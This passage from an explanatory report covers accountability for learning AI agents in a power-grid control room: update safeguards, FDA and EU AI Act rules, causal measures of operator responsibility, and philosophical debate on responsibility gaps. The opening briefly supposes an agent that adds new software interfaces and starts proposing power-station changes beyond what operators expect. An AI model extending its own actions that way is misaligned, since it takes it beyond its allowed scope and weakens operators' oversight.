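A system built on a language model can also change without retraining. It can summarise successful experiences as "skills" and reuse them later. According to the survey, it might also search online for new software interfaces and add them to its available actions. Retraining usually changes how an agent chooses among known actions, but adding interfaces would give it new ones. An operator who believes that the agent can only switch lines might find that it has started to propose changes to power stations.

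People have less opportunity to catch a language model's mistakes at runtime than during design. Engineers who use a model during design can check its output for hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements. At runtime, the model may have to produce the final result itself, and soon enough for it to be useful. The survey recommends giving the model reliable documents to draw on and using feedback from people, the environment or other models, but says these measures only reduce the problem.

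The model's own explanations may not help much. In one study that the survey describes, language models looked for anomalies in system logs and explained them. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that were correct, was only 0.412 out of 1. But six experts with more than ten years' experience rated the explanations 4.42 out of 5 on average for usefulness and readability. A manager who relies on a well-written explanation of what an update changed could approve a bad update.

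Most of this is about potential uses. The researchers found few studies of generative AI in self-adaptive systems and drew largely on neighbouring fields.

### How organisations control updates

The simplest safeguard is to freeze the agent, so that the version in the control room stops learning while the developer trains a new one elsewhere. Operators can then rely on the agent's rule staying the same between updates. A frozen agent can still perform worse over time, because new power plants and changing demand make the grid less like the one it was trained on.

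The new version can run in shadow mode beside the live one, without affecting the grid. Engineers can concentrate on the cases where the two disagree. If the versions give different recommendations for 60 of 1,000 overloads, studying those 60 will show most of what the update changes. Studying only the disagreements will miss errors that both versions share, so engineers should also check a sample of the cases where the versions agree.

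Next comes an approval gate, where a named person decides whether to release the update. This person needs more than an average, because an increase from 95% to 96% would seem to justify approving the agent that fails in storms. Separate results for each kind of weather would reveal that failure and give the person a good reason to refuse the update.

If problems appear after the release, the company can roll back to the previous version. A rollback cannot undo an outage, and it may cause new problems if other software has since adjusted to the update. Operators also need to know about a rollback, because it changes the agent again.

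After an outage, an investigator will want to know whether the previous version would have made the same recommendation. To find out, the company needs to have kept:

- the agent's policy and the code that runs it, for both versions
- the reward, the training data and the simulator behind each version
- the safety limits and the grid model in use at the time
- the exact inputs the agent received and the recommendation it gave
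- the test results, the name of the person who approved the release, and the time it went live

With a language model, the grid company also needs the instructions given to the model, its stored skills and the vendor's version number. The recorded recommendation matters even more because the model may not produce it again. If the model runs on a vendor's computers, the company should have a contract that requires the vendor to keep old versions available.

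Lambert and colleagues propose a document called a Reward Report for systems that keep learning. The report describes what the system optimises and why, whom it may affect, how it works, and how engineers evaluated it and will maintain it. A log at the end records each change. Their examples include a film recommender, a game-playing system and a hypothetical self-driving car merging into traffic. They offer the format as a starting point and do not report that it has prevented any failures.

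### Approving changes in advance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates AI software that counts as a medical device, can approve some changes in advance. Manufacturers normally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, they can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device and then make the changes the plan covers without another review.

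The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a predetermined change control plan have three parts. The description of modifications specifies the changes the manufacturer intends to make, whether they will happen automatically and whether every hospital will receive the same version. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the software, including the results it must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

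A grid company could borrow the FDA's method. Its plan might allow monthly retraining on the latest year of data, as long as the success rate falls by no more than five percentage points in any kind of weather. The agent whose success rate dropped from 95% to 78% in storms would fail this test, and the old version would stay in use. The plan would only protect against problems that its tests can detect, so the update would pass if nobody thought to separate the results by weather.

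### Continued learning under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. After a "substantial modification", it legally becomes a new system and needs a new assessment. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

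Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A substantial change requires a new assessment even if the same company continues to use the system, according to the text of *Article 43.4* on myctrl.tools. A grid company that substantially modifies its own agent also becomes its "provider", the Act's term for the party with the main legal duties.

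Article 15 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. Training on unchecked acceptances would be hard to defend under this rule. In the example of remedies A and B, the agent's recommendations produced the data that raised its confidence in them.

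The line between a routine update and a substantial modification is still unclear. Schnurr lists several borderline cases for software that ranks job applicants, such as retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications, adjusting the scoring weights through the vendor's interface, or replacing the underlying language model with a newer one. Each can change the system's risks. Schnurr also suggests that guidelines should cover changes in human oversight. On that view, a grid company that stopped requiring operators to approve the agent's actions and let them execute automatically might have made a substantial modification without changing the agent's policy.

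Providers can reduce the need for new assessments by describing future changes broadly in the first one. But if the description were as vague as "the system may improve over time", a regulator or grid company would know very little about what it was accepting.

Updating one system can also cause problems in another that nobody has updated. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for its alarms. A planned update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was tested with the old estimates, so its performance may get worse. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification when assessed separately, even though the combination has become riskier.

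Developers often test a new version live by sending some users to it and comparing the results with those of the old one. In a control room, such a trial could leave two operators working with different agents, so both should know which version they have. The Act exempts much research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate, regulated route for such tests.

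The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* puts critical infrastructure in the stand-alone group. In June 2026, Schnurr was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification.

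Some self-optimising systems may fall outside these rules. For critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers safety components, and under the Omnibus, software meant solely to optimise performance does not have a safety function. An agent that prevents dangerous overloads probably has one, while an agent that only reduces energy losses may not. The consequences of a failure can also matter. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which predate the final amendment, would have included an efficiency optimiser in a gas appliance because a malfunction could cause a fire or an explosion.

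### Who authorised a change that no person chose?

Suppose the outage in the power-line case happened the day after an automatic update. Investigators restore the previous version, give it the same inputs and find that it would have recommended a safer action. The new version had been retrained, passed its tests and gone live at 2 a.m. without anyone reviewing it.

People chose to let the agent change, although nobody chose this particular change. The developer's managers approved the training process, the tests and the automatic release. The grid company's managers agreed to accept updates without reviewing them. If a written plan covered the change, the people who approved the plan authorised the change and should be able to explain why they considered that range of changes safe. If the change fell outside the plan, the question is who had the job of detecting this and stopping the release.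 If there was no plan, the managers who put a learning agent into the control room have to explain why they set no limits on it.

This establishes who owes an explanation, but not who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Product liability after an update raises separate legal questions.

The operators' earlier acceptances may have helped to train the new version. The developer could easily overstate their part by saying that the control room had approved this kind of action many times, when each operator accepted one action on one day. The operators did not authorise what the agent learned from them unless the company told them that their clicks would train it and gave them time to check what they accepted.

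## How much of the harm did the operator cause?

An investigator can ask how much the operator's acceptance contributed to the power-line outage before anyone decides whether the operator deserves blame. Engineers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to quantify this contribution. The results differ because the methods measure different things, and some results look like shares of the harm but are not.

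### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in cases about civil wrongs.

Suppose investigators replay the outage in a simulator and find that if the operator had rejected the plan, the first line would have disconnected but the other lines would have carried its load. Accepting the plan was therefore a cause of the outage. The recommendation was also a cause, because without it the operator would have had nothing to accept. So was the developer's choice of simulator, if a better one would have led to a safer plan, and so was the grid company's decision to install the agent. This gives investigators a list of causes but doesn't show how much each one contributed.

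The test also gives the wrong answer in two kinds of case. Halpern illustrates the first with a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have burned the forest, so the test counts neither as a cause. The second is pre-emption, where one cause takes effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so the test doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause.

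The power-line outage could be a case of pre-emption. Suppose the replay instead shows that if the operator had rejected the plan, the first line would have disconnected and the same 20,000 customers would have lost power. By the but-for test, accepting the plan did not cause the outage, even though the switching overloaded the second line. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl handle such cases by letting the investigator keep some facts as they actually were. If the first line stayed connected in the real event, the investigator keeps it connected and changes only the operator's decision to accept the plan. The outage then does not occur, so accepting the plan was a cause.

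### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use this definition to score an act's responsibility for an outcome. An act that was not a cause scores 0, and a cause scores 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote became decisive, so each scores 1/6.

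In the original version of the outage, the recommendation and the acceptance were both necessary, so each scores 1. The developer's and the grid company's choices also score 1 each if the outage would not have happened without them. The four scores would then add up to 4, so they cannot be shares of the harm. *AUDITA* (2026), which describes a method for tracing incidents among several AI agents, uses the same measure and warns that the scores need not add up to 1. The method also treats omissions as possible causes, such as a halt command that nobody sent. In the power-line case, an investigator could include a missing warning about the second line as a possible cause.

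The score can change for reasons that have little to do with the operator. Suppose the company lets either of two operators approve a switching action, and both click "accept". Either click would have been enough, so each operator scores 1/2. An operator who clicked "accept" alone, with the same knowledge and care, would score 1.

### The ResQu model

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, wanted a measure that designers could use before an accident. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), they object that the 1/(N + 1) score requires a known set of actions and a known outcome. A designer needs to know how much influence an operator will have on average across many future situations.

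Their model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For an action X that takes each possible value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and an action that is certain has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about X for someone who knows Y. In the simplest form of the model, Y is the machine's output, X is the action the operator chooses, and

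operator's share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The operator's share ranges from 0, when an observer can predict exactly what the operator will do from the machine's output, to 1, when the output doesn't help the observer predict it at all.

Suppose that an agent recommends each of two switching actions half the time, and the operator follows it in 95% of cases, whichever action it recommends. Both actions remain equally common, so H(X) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

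H(X|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

The operator's share is therefore about 0.29. If the operator follows the agent 99% of the time, the share falls to about 0.08. The share is larger than the override rate because rare, unexpected actions add a lot of uncertainty. A share of 0.29 does not mean the operator decided 29% of the cases or caused 29% of an outage.

The general definition is stricter. It divides the uncertainty that remains about the implemented action, once everything the machine measured, concluded and selected is known, by the total uncertainty about that action. The two shares can differ greatly. Suppose an operator rejects the agent's plan whenever the agent's own sensors report a storm. The recommendation alone is not enough to predict what the operator will do, so the simple share is above zero. Adding the sensor data makes the operator's action fully predictable,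 so the general share is zero, even though the operator supplied the rule about storms.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets while a person decides whether to engage. In their calculations, the person's share depends mainly on how well the person and the weapon can each tell targets from other objects (their sensitivity). When the weapon is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's share drops below 20%, even though the person makes the final decision. The share is 40–60% when both are equally good, and 60–80% when both are equally poor, because the weapon then gives the person little useful information.

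The model assigns the same share of the harm to a human in the loop and a human on the loop if they make the same choices. This result does not account for time. In the power-line case, an operator who runs out of time blocks the action when in the loop but lets it go ahead when on the loop.

### A false alarm at a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, tried the model at a cheese factory in Israel. The factory stores milk in 30 containers, each with a sensor that reports when it is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month a sensor fails and reports that a container is empty when it isn't, and flushing it ruins the milk inside.

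A sensor's alert that a container is empty is correct 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could judge a container's state with 90% accuracy by remembering when they last filled it. Even when an operator believes that a container still holds milk, the alert is therefore right about 99.8% of the time. Flushing then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, because there is a small chance of losing 5,040 shekels' worth of milk and detergent. Walking over to look delays production by 15 minutes and has an expected cost of about 748 shekels. The best policy is therefore always to flush. An operator who follows it does exactly what the sensor indicates, so the ResQu share is zero.

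The researchers then described an incident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and the factory lost 2,000 litres of milk. They asked five members of staff how responsible the operator was. The control-room operator thought the responsibility was low, while the shift supervisor, the quality assurance manager, the chief financial officer and a production-line worker all thought it was high. The supervisor put it at 100%. The managers were more lenient when the loss was smaller and the alert more plausible. The researchers call these answers anecdotal because they asked only one person in each role.

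The managers may have had a better case than the calculation suggests. The shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container usually lasts four hours, so the alert was much more suspicious than an average one. The supervisor pointed out that the operator could have called to ask. The calculation compares flushing only with a 15-minute inspection, but a call that cost less than 11 shekels would have been worthwhile whenever the operator had doubts. If operators made such calls, their judgement would affect what happened and their share would no longer be zero.

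In the dairy example, the operator's share was zero even though pressing the button was a but-for cause of the spoiled milk. The model measures how much the operator's actions depart from what the machine's output would predict, so an operator whose actions are predictable from that output can cause a great deal of damage and still have a share of zero.

### Why a high share can be a bad sign

The share does not depend on how good the operator's decisions are. Suppose one of two switching actions is right in each case, and the agent recommends it 95% of the time. Each action is right in half the cases, and the agent's errors are split evenly between the two.

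| Operator | Follows the agent | Right action taken | ResQu share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 95% | 0 |
| Catches a fifth of the errors and accepts everything else | 99% | 96% | 0.08 |
| Catches every error and accepts everything else | 95% | 100% | 0.29 |
| Overrides 5% of recommendations at random | 95% | 90.5% | 0.29 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 5% | 0 |

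A perfect operator has the same share as one who overrides the agent at random, and an operator who decides by tossing a coin has the highest share. An operator who always does the opposite of what the agent recommends turns every correct recommendation into a wrong action but has a share of zero, because the operator's action can still be predicted exactly from the agent's output.

The measure also doesn't count cases where the operator independently reaches the same conclusion as the agent. An operator who works out each answer from scratch and agrees with the agent 99% of the time has the same share as one who barely looks at the screen and overrides 1% of recommendations at random. Douer and Meyer accurately call their measure the operator's "unique" contribution, but an investigator may care a great deal about whether the operator checked the recommendations.

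In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked people in a laboratory to classify items with help from systems of varying quality. Their model's predictions of the participants' share of responsibility correlated strongly with the measured share and with how responsible participants felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task and had help from a much better system. They relied on the system less than they should have, so their share was higher than the model's optimum.

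The share is also an average over all the situations that can arise, and calculating it requires the system's behaviour to stay stable. If the developer retrains the agent every month, the company has to calculate the share separately for each version. Even then, the company can infer very little about a single decision in March from the operator's average for that month.

### Measures for a single decision

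Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, acknowledge that no one can calculate the average share from a single event. They propose two other measures for an individual decision. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the operator, and the other scores how reasonable the action was given that information.

The information measure uses three sets of probabilities: what a rational operator would believe from the machine's information alone, from the operator's own observations alone, and from both together. The score is 0, meaning the operator contributed nothing, if the combined belief matches the one based on the machine's information alone, and 1 if it matches the one based on the operator's observations alone. Otherwise the score falls between 0 and 1, depending on which of the two the combined belief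 is closer to.

In their example, a warning system reports a problem. The warning alone puts the probability of a problem at 72%. The operator has seen strong evidence that everything is normal, which alone would put it at 1%. Combining the two gives 8%, and the operator's contribution to the information is 79%. The operator ignores the warning, but the warning turns out to be correct. Ignoring it still gets the highest possible score for reasonableness because that choice had the better expected result at the time.

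An advantage of this approach is that it judges a decision by what the operator knew when making it. In the power-line case, suppose the information on the screen implied an 8% risk of an outage if the operator accepted and a 40% risk otherwise. If accepting and rejecting were the only options, accepting was entirely reasonable despite the result. If all of the operator's information came from the agent, the operator contributed none of it.

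The reasonableness score is less useful for comparing two options that are both defensible. It equals e to the power of the difference in expected value between the chosen action and the best one, so it depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the operator could also have checked the second line's load before deciding, which would have reduced the risk to 5%. For an outage affecting 20,000 customers, accepting immediately was worse than checking first by an expected 600 customers. The score for accepting is about 0.55 (e⁻⁰·⁶) if customers are counted in thousands and about 0.002 (e⁻⁶) if they are counted in hundreds, so the same decision can look fairly reasonable or almost indefensible.

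### Comparing each choice with an alternative

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables, such as the operator's choice and the load on each line, and equations for how they affect one another. An investigator can change one variable and calculate what else would have changed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use such models to measure how much an action raised the probability of a harm, given what the person believed at the time. They compare the action with each alternative and reduce the result if the alternative would have been more costly:

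blameworthiness = rise in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The final score is the highest result for any alternative. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The discount for cost explains why people do not usually blame someone for not giving up their own life to save a stranger. Despite its name, the measure covers only some of the conditions that philosophers set for moral blame.

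In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) adapt this method to decisions that people and AI share. They compare a system in which a person makes every decision with one in which the AI decides unless it is unsure, in which case it asks a person. For a particular error, they ask whether the person working alone would also have made it. They also judge each party by what it should have known, so a developer cannot escape responsibility by failing to test its product.

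| Would a person alone have made the error? | Did the AI ask for help? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The person who decided |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed its method of asking for help |
| No | Usually not | The AI and whoever designed its method of asking for help |

A test of the scheme used 5,863 chest X-rays, with a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor. The combined system made 158 errors, 73 of which the stronger network would have avoided on its own. It would also have made the other 85, but the AI had asked for its help with only 2 of them. Under the scheme, the doctor is therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors. No real doctors took part, so the test shows how to sort errors but not how people respond to an AI's advice.

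The scheme fits the power-line case poorly. The agent always asks for help because it needs approval for every action. If the operator working alone would have avoided the outage, the scheme holds the agent and whoever designed how it asks for help responsible, even though it brought in a person as intended. If the operator would have made the same mistake alone, the scheme holds only the operator responsible, for an error that Qi and colleagues describe as beyond the abilities of both operator and agent. The underlying comparison between a choice and its alternatives is more useful than these categories.

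### Applying the comparison to the outage

To apply the comparison, an investigator needs to identify a realistic alternative for each party and estimate the outage risk under that alternative, using what the party should have known when it chose. In this invented example, the parties' actual choices together led to an 8% risk of an outage. N is 10, and the alternatives would have cost the operator 1 unit more, the grid company 2 and the developer 2.5.

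| Party and choice | Alternative | Risk with the alternative | Rise in risk | After the discount for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepted immediately | Check the second line's load first | 5% | 3 points | 2.7 points |
| Grid company installed the agent without a display of predicted loads | Require the display before launch | 4% | 4 points | 3.2 points |
| Developer trained the agent with an outdated limit for the second line | Check the limits against the grid company's records | 2% | 6 points | 4.5 points |

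The developer's choice raised the risk most in this example, although it came long before the alarm. Members of the public may reach a similar view. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro (2026) found that people judged a developer to be highly causal despite its distance from the harm. The developer's choice also affects every similar overload, while the operator's choice affected only one. Over 200 overloads, a rise of 6 percentage points in risk means 12 additional outages.

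The first row can change completely depending on what the operator knew. If the handover notes had warned that the second line was close to its limit, the operator should have expected a 60% risk from accepting and a 40% risk from rejecting. Accepting would then have raised the risk by 20 percentage points compared with rejecting, and probably by more compared with checking the load.

The results also depend on how much weight the investigator gives to cost. If N is 5 instead of 10, the operator and the grid company both score 2.4 points and the developer scores 3. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that this weight is somewhat subjective. Qi and colleagues leave open how to handle a sequence of decisions. That is a serious limitation here because the developer and the grid company had already determined what the operator could see.

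### Why the numbers do not add up to 100%

Some courts divide damages according to each party's contribution, but the three rises in risk don't convert directly into percentages of the outage. They add up to 13 points, while the total risk was only 8%. The rises overlap because more than one alternative could have prevented the same outage. Either an accurate limit for the second line or a check by the operator might have stopped the bad switching action.

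The Shapley value, a method from game theory, does produce shares that add up. It averages the difference each party makes when it joins, across every order in which the parties could join. If the outage required the operator, the grid company and the developer, each gets a third. But if the investigator lists the firm that supplied the simulator as a separate necessary party, each share falls to a quarter, so the operator's share depends on how the investigator draws up the list. Qi and colleagues object to the method because it tends to blame those who contribute most to a task.

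The findings of a structural causal model depend on what the investigator includes in it. Halpern explains that only variables inside the model, not background conditions, can be causes. If an investigator treats the agent's training as background and starts the model when the alarm sounds, the developer's choices cannot appear among the causes. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause can see where their models differ. Comparing models helps only if the grid company, the developer and the operator can all examine the model and propose changes to it.

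### Investigating an accident and designing a role

For a single accident, an investigator should use a structural causal model, because it examines that particular event and can include choices made years earlier. The list of causes is usually more reliable than the scores, which depend on estimated risks and costs. Investigators can check the list by replaying the accident with one choice changed at a time. *AUDITA* requires such a check and reports no score until the software has re-run the incident.

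The ResQu share is more useful when a company is designing the operator's job. Suppose operators in simulator exercises follow the agent's choice between two equally common actions 99.9% of the time. Their share is about 0.01, so the approval step has almost no effect on which actions the company takes. The company could give operators an independent source of information, such as a second forecast of line loads, and see whether the share increases.

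Approval can still be useful when the share is low. If the agent is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the operator catches every error, the share is only 0.01, but the operator prevents every wrong action. The company therefore also needs to measure how many of the agent's errors its operators catch and how many good recommendations they reject.

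## Who is morally responsible for what a machine learned to recommend?

The operator, the grid company and the developer can all have helped cause the power-line outage without any of them deserving blame. Similarly, most people would not blame a driver who causes a crash because a tyre bursts without warning. Before blaming someone, philosophers usually ask whether that person had control over what happened and knew enough about it. Both conditions are harder to meet when software learns how to act, and philosophers have disagreed for more than 20 years about what this means for moral responsibility.

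### Control and knowledge

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) says roughly that people are responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. In the power-line case, each party only partly meets these conditions.

| Party | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Could accept or reject the plan, but had no other remedy ready | Saw the plan, but perhaps not the load on the second line |
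| Developer | Chose the reward, the simulator and the tests, but not this switching action | Knew that some recommendations would be wrong, but not which |
| Grid company | Chose to install the agent and decided what operators would see | Could have found out how often the agent was wrong and how often operators noticed |

None of the people involved foresaw this particular bad recommendation, but ignorance only excuses people who could not reasonably have known better. By ordinary standards of negligence, a developer who used an outdated limit for the second line was careless if they could have checked it in an afternoon, and so was an operator who ignored a warning in the handover notes.

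Responsibility is difficult to assign when everyone took reasonable care. Suppose the limits were correct, the agent passed sensible tests, the display followed expert advice, and the operator made every check possible in 8 minutes. But the agent had learned a switching action that fails under a rare combination of loads, and 20,000 customers lost power.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with the usual rule for machines. Whoever runs a machine is responsible for the results if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. This is fair because the operating manual tells users what the machine will do, which gives them control over it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so people who burn down their house with one are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

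He argues that learning machines break this rule:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on as it gains experience in service.
3. Its manufacturer and its users therefore cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation.
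4. For some of its actions, then, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis.

Matthias concludes that society faces a growing responsibility gap that traditional ideas about responsibility cannot bridge.

One of his examples is a group of lifts that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible value, but it could not have predicted this delay. Some mistakes are unavoidable because a machine that learns by trial and error has to try things that fail.

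The third step depends on what counts as prediction. Matthias concedes in a footnote that manufacturers can make statistical predictions, such as that 97% of lifts will run close to their best performance, but he dismisses these because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But engineers rarely have such guarantees, and a company can often use a known error rate to decide whether a machine is safe enough. In another footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate issue, but it resembles an argument that others make against the gap.

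His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in service. If the developer freezes an agent before release, it can check what the agent recommends in any given situation, though it cannot check every situation. A grid with 50 switches, each open or closed, has more than a million billion possible configurations, even before counting different loads.

### When a person approves each recommendation

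Matthias wrote about machines that act without human intervention, whereas the power-line agent needed approval. He also considers human approval, for a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he rejects this as a trivial solution because the system is meant for places that have no expert. He adds that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or handles too many variables too quickly.

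A control room has experts, but the agent may still have an advantage over them. It may have compared thousands of plans, while the operator has 8 minutes to judge one. The operator decides whether the switching happens, but the power to approve a plan doesn't give them the knowledge to spot a flaw in it.

The operator is therefore responsible for accepting the plan, given what he or she could have checked in the time available. Similarly, pharmacists should check the dose and look for known drug interactions, but nobody blames them for contamination that only a laboratory could have detected. Approval can also make a responsibility gap harder to see, because the log contains the operator's name.

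### Four responsibility gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias identified only one of four gaps, which are illustrated here with versions of the power-line case.

| Gap | What is missing | Power-line example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, but the outage still happened |
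| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | The operator can only tell a colleague that the agent recommended the plan |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to citizens | A state-owned grid company cannot explain the outage to parliament because the developer keeps the agent's design secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The developer's engineers care only about average performance and consider outages the grid company's problem |

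The culpability gap existed before learning machines. In large bureaucracies and companies, many people may each contribute a little to a harm, which philosophers call "the problem of many hands". AI adds contributors and makes their combined effect harder to predict. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and that victims may be less likely to receive compensation.

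Gaps in moral accountability matter even if nobody deserves blame, because people who expect to have to explain themselves tend to think harder about how their actions affect others. In public bodies, software has shifted discretion from officials who met citizens in person to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and whose decisions outsiders rarely see.

An active responsibility gap can exist long before an accident. Some people do not realise they have a duty to prevent harm. Others know their duty but lack the training or independence to fulfil it. For example, a control-room manager may know that operators need to see the predicted loads but give in to pressure to launch the system without that information.

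Closing one gap can leave others open. If experts explain the agent's reasoning a month after the outage, the company can give customers a better account of the outage, but the explanation comes too late to help the operator foresee it. A compensation fund could pay every customer without anyone explaining what happened.

### Is deploying the agent enough?

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the technology does not create a responsibility gap, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, also takes a more optimistic view than Matthias.

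One argument against the responsibility gap is that deploying an unpredictable system is itself a choice, and the people who make it can know enough to be responsible for it. Suppose that the power-line agent handles 200 overloads a year and 5% of its recommendations are bad. Operators catch 40% of the bad ones, and one in ten of the rest causes an outage. The company should then expect 0.6 outages a year, with a more than 80% chance of at least one within three years. Its managers can therefore know that an outage is likely, even though they cannot know when or where it will happen.

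Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept a version of this argument, although they believe in responsibility gaps. In their view, a military commander can be culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable system that then kills civilians unlawfully, and a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads despite knowing that its behaviour is not predictable enough. They find it more controversial to apply this reasoning to the technology's developers, who have less power over such decisions.

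Someone who thinks there is a culpability gap can reply that a deliberate choice may also be the right one. Suppose the company would have had two outages a year without the agent. Installing it was then a good decision based on good information, and it would be strange to blame the managers for the 0.6 outages a year that remain. They should be able to explain their decision, but if nobody did anything wrong, the culpability gap still exists.

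Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist but do not consider them a moral problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. They would tolerate the same from AI if it reduces overall risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI, and they warn against letting engineers settle the question. Courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions in medical negligence cases, partly because those opinions can reflect the profession's own interests.

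John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. For example, power grid operators who must cut off one district to save the others might be relieved to leave that choice to a machine. Residents of that district would still want to know who set the machine's priorities.

Nyholm and Lang, writing about medical AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect, suggest that the people involved fill the gaps by voluntarily taking on some moral responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. A grid company could do this by promising customers that it will answer for every switching action, whether a person or the agent chose it.

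In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". His original argument concerned harm for which nobody deserves blame, whereas these companies and people may well deserve blame but avoid it.

### Too many responsible people

Maximilian Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that harm caused by AI usually has too many responsible people rather than too few. By "responsible" he means answerable, in the sense that others can legitimately demand that they explain and justify their conduct. He proposes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this answerability "strict" because it does not require them to have done anything wrong.

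Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over and kills a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but he caused the death, and every driver has a duty to guard against collisions. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the child's family an answer, which may be only that he did his best and could not prevent the death.

Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason to act does not disappear when a person fails to act on it. Parents who had good reason to take their children to the beach today, and did not, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver should do the next best thing for the family, and dismissing the death as bad luck would be disrespectful. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases but does not claim to have proved it.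 On a rival view, which he attributes to the philosopher David Shoemaker, people are answerable only for harm that reflects their judgement, so the driver, whose judgement was sound, would not be answerable.

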